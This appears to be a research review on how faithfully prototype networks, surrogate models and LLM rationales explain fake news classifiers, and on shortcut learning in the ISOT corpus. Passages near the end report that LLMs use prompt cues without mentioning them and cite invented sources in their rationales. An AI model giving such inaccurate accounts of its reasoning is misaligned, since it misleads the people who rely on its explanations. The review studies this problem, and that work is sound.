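An experiment on handwritten digits shows that a prototype can mislead when it is shown without its weights. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network that separates zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. It has four prototypes, which a decoder turns back into pictures. One picture was clearly a zero, but when the researchers converted that prototype's weights into percentages, 66% went to "other digits". The twelve test images nearest to this prototype were all zeros, and the network labelled them all correctly, so the other prototypes must have outweighed it. A user who saw only the picture would have taken it as evidence for "zero". A fake news classifier could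 likewise show a scandal story beside a "fake" verdict when the story's prototype had pushed the score towards "true".

### Deletion tests

Proto-lm had passed a test of faithfulness before this criticism appeared. Xie and colleagues adapted two measures that DeYoung and co-workers had designed for highlighted words. If p(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label for text x, and r is the highlighted part, then

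comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the important words should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because those words alone should be enough to support the label. Suppose a classifier gives the senator story a 0.90 probability of being fake and highlights "insiders confirm". If the probability falls to 0.40 without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.50. If it is 0.85 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. Both results would suggest that the classifier relied on the highlighted words, although a two-word text is so unlike the training articles that its score may not mean much.

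Xie and colleagues deleted or kept prototypes in the last layer instead of words in the text. Koulogeorge and colleagues object that this test never used the displayed training texts. The test showed that the prototypes' learned vectors affected the verdict, which was already clear because the network adds up its scores from them. Replacing every displayed text with an unrelated one would not have changed the results of either deleting or keeping prototypes.

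There appears to be no measure that tests whether the right examples appear and whether they represent the prototypes accurately. The available measures mostly concern words or image regions. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) implements 22 measures for image networks, 13 of them new. The case against ProtoTEx and proto-lm therefore rests on the definition of faithfulness and on how the networks calculate their scores. This is enough to refute the claim that they are faithful by design, but it doesn't show how often the examples would mislead newsroom staff.

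To test whether the displayed texts are good substitutes for the prototypes, a researcher could replace each prototype with the embedding of its displayed text, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many verdicts change. The texts would be good substitutes if 1% of verdicts changed, but not if 30% did.

### Repairing the explanations

Koulogeorge and colleagues propose moving each prototype, after training, onto the embedding of its nearest training text, so that the text shown to the user is exactly what the network compares with the input. They also remove negative weights and rank the prototypes by weight times similarity instead of closeness alone.

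After the repair, accuracy rose by less than a percentage point on average for proto-lm and ProtoPatient. For ProtoTEx it fell by about 3 points on average, with large differences between encoders. The table gives ProtoTEx's accuracy before and after the repair on three tasks: judging film reviews, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

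| Encoder | Film reviews | Answers a question | Follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.8 → 91.1 | 90.3 → 82.0 | 66.7 → 53.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.0 → 92.3 | 92.3 → 83.5 | 60.0 → 52.7 |
| BART-large | 95.9 → 94.6 | 93.2 → 88.9 | 77.6 → 63.1 |
| ELECTRA | 94.8 → 95.0 | 92.2 → 92.3 | 73.2 → 72.2 |
| Llama-2-7b | 94.3 → 94.3 | 93.6 → 93.5 | 81.0 → 81.3 |

Koulogeorge and colleagues call the losses minor, which is fair for ELECTRA and Llama-2, but BART-large, the encoder in the main version of ProtoTEx, lost 14.5 points on the last task. That task has only two possible answers, so the repaired BERT and RoBERTa versions did little better than guessing. Koulogeorge and colleagues suggest this is probably because ProtoTEx doesn't assign its prototypes to classes in advance, so the nearest training text may belong to the wrong class.

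If the displayed texts had been good substitutes for the prototypes, using them in the calculation should have made little difference. The large losses suggest that they were poor substitutes in some versions of ProtoTEx, although the repair also changed the weights, which may explain part of the loss. The tasks did not include propaganda, so it remains unknown how well the sentences that Das and colleagues published, such as the one about a "witch hunt", represent their prototypes.

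Moving prototypes onto training texts can also make the prototypes less varied. When proto-lm had many prototypes but few texts to move them onto, accuracy generally dropped a lot, probably because too many prototypes had to draw on the same texts. Still, after training on short film reviews, repaired networks did better than unrepaired ones on longer reviews and on tweets, so the repair didn't tie them too closely to their training data.

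#### Ranking by contribution

The new ranking rule suits proto-lm, which multiplies its weights by similarities. In ProtoTEx, however, Koulogeorge and colleagues apply it to raw distances, which are larger for texts that are less alike. With only positive weights, a label can gain points only from prototypes that are far from the text. In the worked verdict, the weights for "propaganda" were −1, −1 and +1. Setting the negative weights to zero leaves only the distance of 3 from the ordinary sentence, so the rule would choose that sentence to explain why the new one is propaganda. This explanation matches the calculation, but it would baffle a reader who expects similar examples.

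Another difficulty is that the rule looks only at the winning label. A prototype that adds 5 points to "fake" and 5 points to "true" has no effect on the verdict, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. The rule could still rank it first. With two labels, a better measure of a prototype's contribution to a "fake" verdict is

(weight for "fake" − weight for "true") × similarity

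This gives zero for the irrelevant prototype and a negative number for any prototype that counts against the verdict. It also works for ProtoTEx, with distance in place of similarity, as long as the display shows whether the points come from closeness or distance.

### What the encoder treats as similar

Even if every prototype exactly matched its displayed example, the encoder would remain as opaque as before, as Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from image classification. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. ProtoPNet's prototypes are already exact embeddings of training patches, so a mismatch between prototypes and displayed examples can't explain the problems they found.

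Researchers trained three versions of ProtoPNet, each with a different encoder, to recognise 200 species of bird. In one experiment, they started with a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. They then searched for noise that would move the match elsewhere, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People can't see such changes, but afterwards the head prototype matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than before. The model still classified the species correctly.

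Carefully designed noise is unlikely to occur by accident, so Hoffmann and colleagues also tested JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint marks. They heavily compressed the training images for a randomly chosen half of the species, then tested the networks on compressed and uncompressed photographs of those species. Although the two versions of each photograph looked almost identical, the similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply for the uncompressed ones, and accuracy fell too. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks. The explanations showed only matching parts of birds, so a user had no way to find this out.

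The reported similarities were accurate in both experiments, since ProtoPNet used those numbers. The error arises when a person looks at the two patches and decides what makes them similar. The same error could occur with a text classifier if one group of training articles contained stray formatting characters. The display would show two articles about corruption and the reader would notice the shared subject, but the match might depend on the characters.

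Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Training on altered images made ProtoPNet more resistant to these problems but less accurate. They also point out that people easily notice when a head is matched to a stomach, but would find a mismatch harder to notice in a medical scan. Mismatches are probably hard to notice in news articles too, because almost any two articles share something that a reader could mistake for the reason they were matched.

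In the digit experiments in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, the researchers fixed a network's prototypes at random values and trained only the other parts. Accuracy was about the same as with learned prototypes, and the decoder still drew sharp digits, because the encoder had learned to arrange the images around the random prototypes. The classification still depended on distances to the prototypes, as the argument for faithfulness by design requires, but the reasons for those distances lay entirely in the encoder.

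### Randomising the weights

The model randomisation test checks whether a method selects the same examples when random numbers replace a network's trained weights. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* applied this test to two image, two text and two tabular datasets. For each test item, the researchers ranked the training items by similarity in the trained model and again in the random one, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the trained weights had no effect on the ranking, and a value near 0 means the ranking depended on them.

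Distances between raw inputs failed automatically, with a correlation of 1. Distances that used all of a network's hidden layers also failed, with correlations above 0.7 on some datasets. Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer passed. This is encouraging for text prototype networks, which usually look for the nearest training text at a similar point in the network.

Passing this test proves little, however. A random encoder places texts arbitrarily, so almost any explanation that uses the encoder's output will change. The bird-image networks would probably pass too, since their similarity scores depended heavily on training, including what they had learned about compression marks. The test can rule out examples that ignore the model, but it can't identify which features of a text the model used.

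In the study's same-class test, the nearest training item by Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer belonged to the predicted class 88% of the time on average, so about one explanation in eight would have shown an example from another class. The figure for influence functions was only 37%, because they repeatedly selected a few training items with unusually large gradients, whatever the test item was. The cosine similarity of gradients, which ignores their size, reached 99.6%.

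The researchers included this test because people stop trusting a model whose explanations look illogical, but the test can conflict with faithfulness. For example, a complete explanation of the propaganda verdict in the worked example has to include an ordinary sentence that contributed to the verdict but would fail the same-class test.

### Robust verdicts

Prototype networks for text appear to be harder to fool than ordinary classifiers, although Hoffmann's results might suggest that they are especially fragile. In the tests by Sourati and colleagues from the previous section, attacks aimed at a particular model fooled the prototype network less often than the ordinary classifier in all 45 combinations of encoder, dataset and attack program. On news articles sorted by topic, for example, TextFooler, a program that substitutes synonyms, succeeded 76.5% of the time against BART and 62.2%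 against the version with prototypes. On film reviews, its success rate fell from 100% to 73.1%.

Resistance to rewording is an advantage for a fake news detector, but it concerns the verdict and not the explanation. A classifier that labels everything "fake" would resist every rewording of a fake article, but readers could learn nothing from an example about how it treats a particular story. In the bird experiment, the species label stayed the same despite the noise, while the match between prototype and image became absurd.

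If an edit removes the phrase that the classifier relied on, a faithful explanation should change, even if the verdict stays the same for some other reason. A useful experiment would be to replace words that the classifier has been shown to ignore and check that the same examples appear, then replace words that it has been shown to use and check that the examples or their contributions change. The attack success rates that Sourati and colleagues report measure only changes in the verdict.

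### How many prototypes guarantee a verdict

A display of three or five prototypes leaves out others that might have changed the verdict. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) developed a method to check this in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input that guarantees its label, so any other input with those facts must get the same label. In an abductive latent explanation, the facts are similarities between prototypes and the input's embedding.

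They illustrate the idea with an imaginary network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying and adding gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the verdict is "royal". A display with room for one prototype would show the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8. The user would learn nothing about the other similarities except that each is 8 or less. Another image could have the same beak score and similarities of 6 and 7 to the two emperor prototypes. Its scores would be 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the verdict would be "emperor", but the display would still show the royal's beak.

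Adding the next most similar prototype, the emperor's neck patch, is enough to guarantee the verdict. Its similarity is 3, so the three prototypes not on display can have similarities of at most 3. In the best case for "emperor", the emperor's beak and the black back both score 3 and the royal's crests score 0, but "royal" still has the higher total, 95 to 81. The guarantee depends on the neck patch because its low score limits how strong the remaining evidence for "emperor" can be. A display that shows only supporting examples would leave it out, because it is evidence for the losing label.

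To find such an explanation, the program adds prototypes in order of similarity and works out the worst case after each one until no other label can score highest. Soria and colleagues applied this to ProtoPNet models that started with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of prototypes needed.

| Images | All verdicts | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.8 | 8.8 | none tested |
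| Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Ten kinds of object | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| A hundred kinds of object | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The usual ProtoPNet display of ten prototypes was therefore too short, on average, to guarantee the verdict for everything except handwritten digits. The omitted prototypes may not have decided most verdicts, because the method allows for every combination of similarities that the displayed ones don't rule out, including many that no real photograph would produce. The numbers measure how many prototypes are needed to be certain of the verdict, and most users need less than certainty.

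On every dataset where the network made mistakes, wrong verdicts needed more prototypes than correct ones. This is probably because the winning label is often only slightly ahead when the network is wrong, so the program has to rule out more possibilities. Soria and colleagues suggest using the size of an explanation as a sign of uncertainty. If a verdict on the senator story needed 400 prototypes when most needed 50, a fact-checker who knew this would have a reason to look at it more carefully.

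The program needs fewer facts if it also uses the distances between prototypes. If the senator story is 1 away from prototype A, and A is 5 away from prototype B, the story must be between 4 and 6 away from B, so one known distance limits many others. For the ten kinds of object, this cut the average number of facts from 41.4 to 8.7. For larger photographs it often produced thousands of facts, because ProtoPNet compares each prototype with many patches of the image. The ten-object network is the closest match for ProtoTEx because it had only one embedding per image, just as ProtoTEx has one per sentence. A short guarantee may therefore be possible for text, but readers would have to trust the program's geometry because they couldn't check it by looking at the examples.

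The number of prototypes needed also depends on the network's design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other kinds of image network and compared them on flowers, pets and birds. ProtoPNet needed 99 to 314 prototypes on average when the program added them in order of similarity. PIP-Net, whose weights are never negative and mostly zero, needed as few as 18 for birds and 30 for pets. A prototype with a weight of zero for every label can't affect the verdict, so the program never has to rule it out. This suggests that anyone building a prototype network for news should train it to use few prototypes per verdict, rather than select a few to display afterwards.

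Nobody appears to have applied the method to text. The worked propaganda verdict suggests that the closest examples would often not be enough to guarantee a verdict there either. Its two closest prototypes, both propaganda, had squared distances of 0.5 and 2. From those two, a reader could tell only that the ordinary sentence's squared distance was at least 2. If it were exactly 2, the propaganda score would be −0.5 and the verdict would be "not propaganda". Showing every prototype is feasible for ProtoTEx, which has 20, each represented by one sentence, but not for a version of proto-lm with 1,000. In either case the guarantee covers only the steps from the embedding onward, so it would also hold for a network that had learned to recognise compression marks.

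## Can prototypes explain a large language model that judges news?

A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4o mini or Llama, can label an article "fake" or "true" when a user asks. Its developers trained it on text of every kind, so it usually has no final layer with one score for each label, and no labelled articles from which to choose prototypes. Its standards are also hard to identify. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports tests in which three models rated the reliability of news outlets without being told the criteria of NewsGuard or MBFC, two organisations that publish such ratings. The models' answers roughly matched the published ratings, though the errors were unevenly spread across the political spectrum, so the models evidently judged in consistent ways that nobody had written down.

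If the model's weights are public, as Llama's are, a researcher can compare articles by their embeddings and choose post-hoc prototypes. OpenAI keeps GPT-4o mini's weights private, so outsiders can only send it text and read its answers, but those answers are enough to build a surrogate model.

### Training a surrogate on the model's answers

To build ProtoSurE, Wei and colleagues first gave each text to the LLM they wanted to explain, the target, and recorded its verdict. For hotel reviews, the prompt asked for only the letter A (positive) or B (negative). They collected 2,000 verdicts for each combination of model and dataset. The verdicts don't have to be checked for accuracy, because the surrogate only learns to predict the target's answers.

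A program then cuts each text into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and a separate encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. The encoder gives extra weight to words that influenced the target. Wei and colleagues found those words by tracing gradients through the target's layers, which requires access to its weights. However, this step raised agreement with the target by less than one percentage point.

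The prototypes start at the centres of clusters of training sentences and move during training. For every sentence hᵢ and prototype pₖ, the surrogate calculates the cosine similarity and multiplies it by a learned weight for each label. It then adds up the results:

score(label) = Σᵢ Σₖ (weight of pₖ for the label) × cos(hᵢ, pₖ)

Training mainly lowers the cross-entropy between these scores and the target's verdicts. Two smaller loss terms pull each prototype towards a training sentence and keep the prototypes distinct. The reader sees the training sentence nearest to each prototype, so the mismatch that Koulogeorge and colleagues measured in ProtoTEx can also occur here.

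### The hotel review example

Wei and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a positive hotel review of three sentences:

| Subject of the sentence | Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless room, comfortable bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Helpful staff | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Breakfast | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
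| Total | | | | 2.02 |

The score for "negative" is 0.45, so the surrogate's verdict is "positive". The table shows only the largest contribution from each sentence. With 20 prototypes, the full calculation would have 60 products for each label.

The numbers appear to be illustrative, because they stay the same when the example sentence changes. In the published paper, the breakfast "exceeded expectations". In an earlier version by Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), *Learning to Explain*, the guest found only a few cold pastries but liked the coffee. Both sentences have a similarity of 0.75 and contribute 0.45. A real encoder might also score them alike if it grouped sentences by subject, and a complaint about breakfast would then raise the "positive" score. In news, "insiders confirm the payment" and "insiders deny the payment" could match the same prototype.

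The surrogate also scores each sentence separately and ignores sentence order. Suppose an article repeats the claim about the senator and then adds, "Bank records show that this is false." The second sentence can't cancel the first, because the surrogate can't link "this" to the claim.

### Agreement and faithfulness results

The tests used film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries on four topics and consumer complaints about four kinds of financial service, but no news. Across four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, ProtoSurE's classifications matched the target model's 89.6% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 70.2%, for the smallest model on encyclopedia topics, to 98.7%, for Mistral-7B on hotel reviews.

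On easy tasks, a surrogate can agree closely with its target without learning anything specific to it. If two classifiers each label 95% of reviews correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of reviews. A prototype network trained on human labels would be a useful comparison. If ProtoSurE matched the target's mistakes more often than that network did, it would have learned something specific to the target.

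Wei and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness by removing the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked as most important. They report an average score of 0.192 in their main table, against 0.138 for the next best method, integrated gradients, which scores individual words. The 12 results in the table average 0.175, not 0.192, but this is still the highest average. Removing only the top-ranked sentence reversed the target's verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 13.2% for integrated gradients.

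ProtoSurE's results were much weaker for GPT-4o mini, the only closed model tested. Comprehensiveness on hotel reviews was 0.005, so removing the sentences ProtoSurE identified as important barely changed the model's confidence. The correlation between a sentence's rank and the effect of removing it was −0.239, so higher-ranked sentences tended to matter less. ProtoSurE still did better than the other methods on both measures, but these results are poor support for using it to explain a closed model.

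Like the deletion tests on proto-lm, these tests do not cover the displayed examples. If the target becomes less confident without the sentence about helpful staff, that sentence probably mattered, but the target may not have compared it with anything like the "service" prototype.

### When the surrogate and the model disagree

The surrogate agrees with the LLM on 89.6% of texts on average, so it gives a different verdict for about one in ten. If the LLM labels the senator story "fake" and the surrogate labels it "true", the prototypes explain a verdict that the LLM didn't give. The system can detect this by comparing the two answers, and it should then withhold the explanation. Many of these cases are likely to be borderline articles, for which an editor would most want an explanation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are only as faithful as the surrogate's approximation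 of the LLM.

An LLM and its surrogate may reach the same verdict for different reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Suppose that, of 1,000 articles, 980 have either both a newswire dateline and a sober tone or neither. If the LLM judges by the dateline and the surrogate by the tone, they agree on 98% of the articles, but the surrogate's explanations for all 980 give the wrong reason for the LLM's verdict. Only the other 20 articles can reveal the difference.

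LLMs can also give different answers to the same prompt. If a model labels an article "fake" in seven runs out of ten, a surrogate that always gives the article the same label can match at most seven of the ten.

LIME has a narrower task because each of its surrogates covers only one article. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) applied it to neural classifiers trained on the ISOT corpus in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*. They warn that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same verdict and that small changes to the text can alter an explanation considerably. A local surrogate therefore doesn't establish the classifier's actual reason for a verdict.

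If the LLM can search the web, it may find a court record that confirms the senator story and change its verdict from "fake" to "true", even though the article stays the same. ProtoSurE takes only the article as input, so it can't represent the court record as the reason for the change.

### Giving the model past cases

Unlike ProtoSurE, the 2025 version of *RoE-FND* uses examples before the verdict, giving the LLM lessons from similar past news. The system in the *RoE-FND* paper published in November 2026 instead stores short guidelines and looks them up by the kind of disagreement they help resolve.

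To create the guidelines, an LLM analyses training items using evidence from a search or from the dataset. When it mislabels one, the system gives it the correct label and prompts it for a second analysis. An LLM is then prompted to compare the two analyses and turn the main difference into a guideline that mentions no names. The system keeps the guideline only if adding it to the original prompt corrects the mistake.

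For a new item, the LLM writes one analysis freely and another defending the opposite verdict. It identifies the main point on which they differ, retrieves three guidelines relevant to that point, and scores both analyses against them.

In a published example, the system had learned from a video about military training robots to look at a post's underlying meaning and not its dramatic wording. It later received a post saying that China had just invented an "invisibility cloak". Both analyses found that Chinese researchers had built experimental cloaking technology, but one rejected the post as misleading and the other accepted it despite the exaggeration. Both scored 7 on scientific support. On the guideline about meaning, the analysis rejecting the post scored 6 and the one accepting it scored 8, so the system answered "true", which matched the label. An editor might well object to a guideline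 that excuses dramatic wording, and could do so because the guideline is visible, whereas three similar articles would not have revealed it.

The 2026 paper also compares ways of retrieving the guidelines. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts on Chinese claims (CHEF) and on claims from two American fact-checking sites:

| Retrieval | CHEF | Snopes | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the point of disagreement | 82.8 | 82.4 | 74.3 |
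| At random | 69.4 | 79.3 | 67.3 |
| By similarity of the news | 66.0 | 78.2 | 68.3 |

Choosing guidelines from similar news was worse than choosing them at random on two datasets and only one point better on the third. This suggests two stories about the same subject may need quite different checks, which is a problem for any display that justifies a verdict with similar articles. However, the 2025 version reports the same 82.8% and 82.4% for a system that retrieved by similar news. The two accounts conflict, so the comparison needs repeating.

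The changes in accuracy show that the retrieved guidelines affect verdicts, but not that a particular guideline decided a particular case. The check on each new guideline comes closer to showing this, but the LLMs ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes answers vary between runs, so some mistakes may have disappeared by chance. The LLM could also have favoured one analysis from the start and written scores to match. Repeating the cloak example many times with and without the guideline about meaning would test whether that guideline affected the verdict, but *RoE-FND* reports no such experiment.

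### Asking the model for its reasons

An LLM can also explain a verdict in prose, but some systems generate the explanation after the verdict, so it can't be the reason for the verdict. *Propasafe-Hybrid* (Kimmeth, Roy and Sharma, 2026) presents a propaganda detector in which a BERT classifier flags sentences, and GPT-5.2 then names the propaganda technique and explains it. A flagged sentence stays highlighted even if GPT-5.2 finds no propaganda in it.

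In *Verifiable by construction*, Shupta, Radiuk and colleagues tie the written explanation more closely to the verdict. A simpler classifier labels the article, another program estimates which features most influenced the label, and an LLM is told to describe those features without adding outside information. The researchers call the result faithful by design, but that depends on accurate estimates and on the LLM following its instructions.

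When an LLM writes its reasons before its verdict, the reasons can influence the verdict because they are part of the text it is generated from. But a convincing rationale is weak evidence that they did, because an LLM can argue for either side. The system in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) relies on this ability. It has an LLM write one rationale for "true" and one for "false", on the expectation that the correct side will have the better argument. LLMs also invent grounds for their verdicts. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese fact-checking, includes an example that cites unnamed "reputable media outlets".

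Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, tested how much each step of a rationale supports its verdict. They removed one step at a time and calculated

Δ = log P(verdict | claim, all steps) − log P(verdict | claim, all steps except this one)

where P is the probability that a model gives to the verdict. If it is 0.80 with every step and 0.84 without one of them, Δ is about −0.05, so that step weakened the case. In rationales that reached the correct verdict, 42.85% of the steps had a negative Δ. Only 2.8% of these rationales had two steps that were enough to support the verdict almost as well as the full text, and 12.9% needed no more than four.

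Readers therefore have to read a lot of unhelpful reasoning. But Wang and colleagues calculated the probabilities with a small model, while larger models wrote the rationales. The results show how well the rationales support the verdict for the small model, and the larger models may have relied on different steps.

Experiments with hints provide more direct evidence, though on tasks other than news. Researchers put a cue in the prompt, check whether it changes the model's answer, and then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. According to the summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), models, including recent reasoning models, often used such cues without mentioning them. This is probably because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* explains, an LLM produces an account of its decision the same way it produces any other text, without access to a record of how it reached that decision.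 *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments that found a similar weakness in people, who gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the researchers had secretly altered.

A newer approach checks the written reasoning against the model's internal activity. VERITAS, the detector in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), translates hidden states into words and follows them as the model writes. It identified unfaithful reasoning better than the alternatives on two benchmarks, neither about news. Its developers advise treating its output as a diagnostic aid. Because it needs the hidden states, it can't examine a closed model.

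The hint experiment needs only the model's answers, so a newsroom could run it on any LLM. It could add a newswire dateline to the senator story and ask for a new verdict. If the verdict reliably changed from "fake" to "true" while the rationale cited the story's good sourcing, the rationale would have omitted the cue that changed the verdict. The same test would work on ProtoSurE's prototypes and on retrieved guidelines.

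## Do prototypes reveal when a detector has learned the publisher instead of the truth?

All the true articles in the ISOT corpus came from Reuters, and Verma found the agency's name in 99.2% of them but in only 0.04% of the fake ones. The name is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with whether the news is true. Prototypes show readers training articles, so they should be a good way to notice shortcuts.

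### What classifiers learn from ISOT

Verma trained simple classifiers on weighted counts of words and word pairs, then removed possible shortcuts to see how much the scores fell. One shortcut was the subject that ISOT lists for each article, separately from the text. The true articles have only two subjects, "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and no fake article has either. A classifier given only the subject had a perfect F1 score.

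| What the classifier saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject only | 1.000 |
| Title and text | 0.9935 |
| Title and text, no duplicate articles | 0.9865 |
| Title and text, no agency name | 0.9886 |
| Title and text, neither | 0.9814 |

Without a clean-up, 19.4% of the test articles are word-for-word duplicates of training articles. Removing these duplicates and the agency's name lowered the score from 0.9935 to 0.9814. In the abstract, Verma also attributes the fall to removing a third leak, the subject field, but the classifier that scored 0.9935 was never given that field.

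This fall is very small. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, and F1 was still 0.926. These included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from the way websites publish pictures. Verma calls the remaining signal a register, or general manner of writing, and no list of banned words will remove it.

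Verma also trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The true articles used for training covered American politics, and those used for testing covered world news. DistilBERT, which had scored 0.9993 on a random split of the corpus, fell to 0.26 and labelled about three-quarters of the true articles "fake". A different cut-off between "fake" and "true" would have raised its score to 0.80, but the developer would have had no reason to change it, because the model scored 0.9995 on held-out articles about the training subjects. Both sets of true articles came from Reuters, so if DistilBERT had learned only the agency's style, it should have recognised the world news. It had probably learned a mixture of publisher and subject.

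The last test used LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims checked by PolitiFact. Verma trained three models on all of ISOT and measured their ROC-AUC on 1,267 of these claims. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model gives a random fake claim a higher "fake" score than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.54 to 0.57, and all three were less accurate than a rule that calls every claim true. Verma acknowledges that the change of format may explain part of the failure, since the claims average 18 words and the ISOT articles 415. Even so, there is little sign that the models had learned anything general about truth.

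Other corpora have a similar problem. Kočí (2023), in *Automated Truth Discovery*, trained two classifiers on NELA-GT-2021, where each article inherits its publisher's label. Kočí first removed source names and other giveaway keywords. On 46 hand-picked articles, the simpler classifier still misclassified every unreliable article about football and every reliable one about science, which suggests it was judging reliability by topic.

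### What a faithful prototype would show

Even a prototype network with none of the faults described in the earlier sections can mislead readers if it is trained on ISOT. Its prototypes are real articles, and the display shows exactly how much each one contributed. When it labels a new article "true", it shows a typical Reuters report, with a dateline, a weekday and a quote from an official followed by "said". This explanation is faithful, because the classifier did respond to the resemblance. But a reader is likely to see a sober, well-sourced report and conclude that the new article is reliable for the same reasons.

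Since the examples usually share a topic, a style and a source with the new article, the reader can't tell which of these mattered. To tell whether the detector relies on the source or the truth, the reader would need to see a false report from Reuters or a true one from a publisher in the fake class. Verma points out that no publisher in ISOT has articles with both labels. A rule about publishers therefore fits the training data as well as a rule about truth, and a reader who sees only training articles can't tell which one the detector learned, however well an algorithm selects them.

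Nkalashe's dissertation suggests that readers use features of the fake prototypes, such as their short length, capitals, adjectives and pronouns, to judge how likely a text is to be fake. This can easily mislead them, because in ISOT these features may simply reflect how partisan websites differ from Reuters. Fake articles aren't even shorter on average across the whole corpus. In Verma's cleaned version, they averaged 437 words, compared with 396 for true articles.

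### Topic phrases and publisher words

Nkalashe removed publication names from the ISOT text to keep the models from learning them, so the prototypes could hardly have revealed the agency's name. The key phrases extracted from the prototypes were mostly about politics. Those from the MMD-critic set included "political crisis" and "michelle obama trip", and those from the influential articles included "incoming president" and "trump administration week". One fragment contained "nyt", presumably the New York Times, but none of the phrases pointed to a newswire.

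Nkalashe also applied SHAP to an LSTM trained on ISOT. SHAP estimates how much each word changes a model's output, averaged over many combinations of the other words. The top 20 words included political ones such as "election" and "obama", but also "reporting", "wire", "told", "senior" and "earlier". The last five are common in agency reports ("a senior official told reporters earlier"), so they are a better hint that the model had learned a style of publishing. They are only a hint, because "wire" could also be part of a website's name, and someone who didn't know where the articles came from might not recognize the pattern.

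This doesn't show that SHAP is better than prototypes at finding shortcuts. KeyBERT, which extracted the phrases, would have missed "told" and "earlier" even if they occurred in every true prototype, because no article is about them. The SHAP list also comes from a classifier, whereas MMD-critic chose its prototypes without one. A fairer comparison would find the words that are more common in the true prototypes than in the fake ones, then check whether they affect the LSTM's predictions.

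Prototypes have a better chance of revealing that a detector has learned the publisher in the COVID collection, because its text still contained publishers' names. Phrases from its prototypes included "covid indiatodaymagazine", "theguardian world covid" and "cnbc reported coronavirus". The first two are direct clues to the publishers' Twitter accounts that supplied the true posts. Nkalashe, however, commented on the tone of the phrases. Someone looking for signs of truth can miss a clue to the publisher even when the prototype shows it.

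### Tests with planted shortcuts

When a shortcut occurs naturally in the training data, researchers can't easily tell exactly what the classifier relies on. Some therefore plant a shortcut in the data themselves, confirm that the model has learned it, and test whether an explanation reveals it.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, did this with film reviews. In one version, they inserted one of six ordinary adjectives into positive training reviews. In the others, they used common first names or changed the pronouns. They then put the same words into both positive and negative test reviews, so the words no longer predicted the label and misled the model. Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each tried three kinds of explanation. For each kind, they saw ten misclassified reviews and had to name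 the planted words. They could also type their own text to see how the model responded.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential examples with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

With influential examples alone, most participants gave up early, even though Pezeshkpour and colleagues had told them to look for specific words that went with a label. That gave them a big advantage over a newsroom auditor. Nine people are too few to show whether highlighting words in the examples is better than highlighting them in the review, but the result for examples alone is very poor. An ordinary adjective is harder to spot than a dateline, and influential examples are not prototypes, but prototypes would also require readers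 to work out what several long texts have in common.

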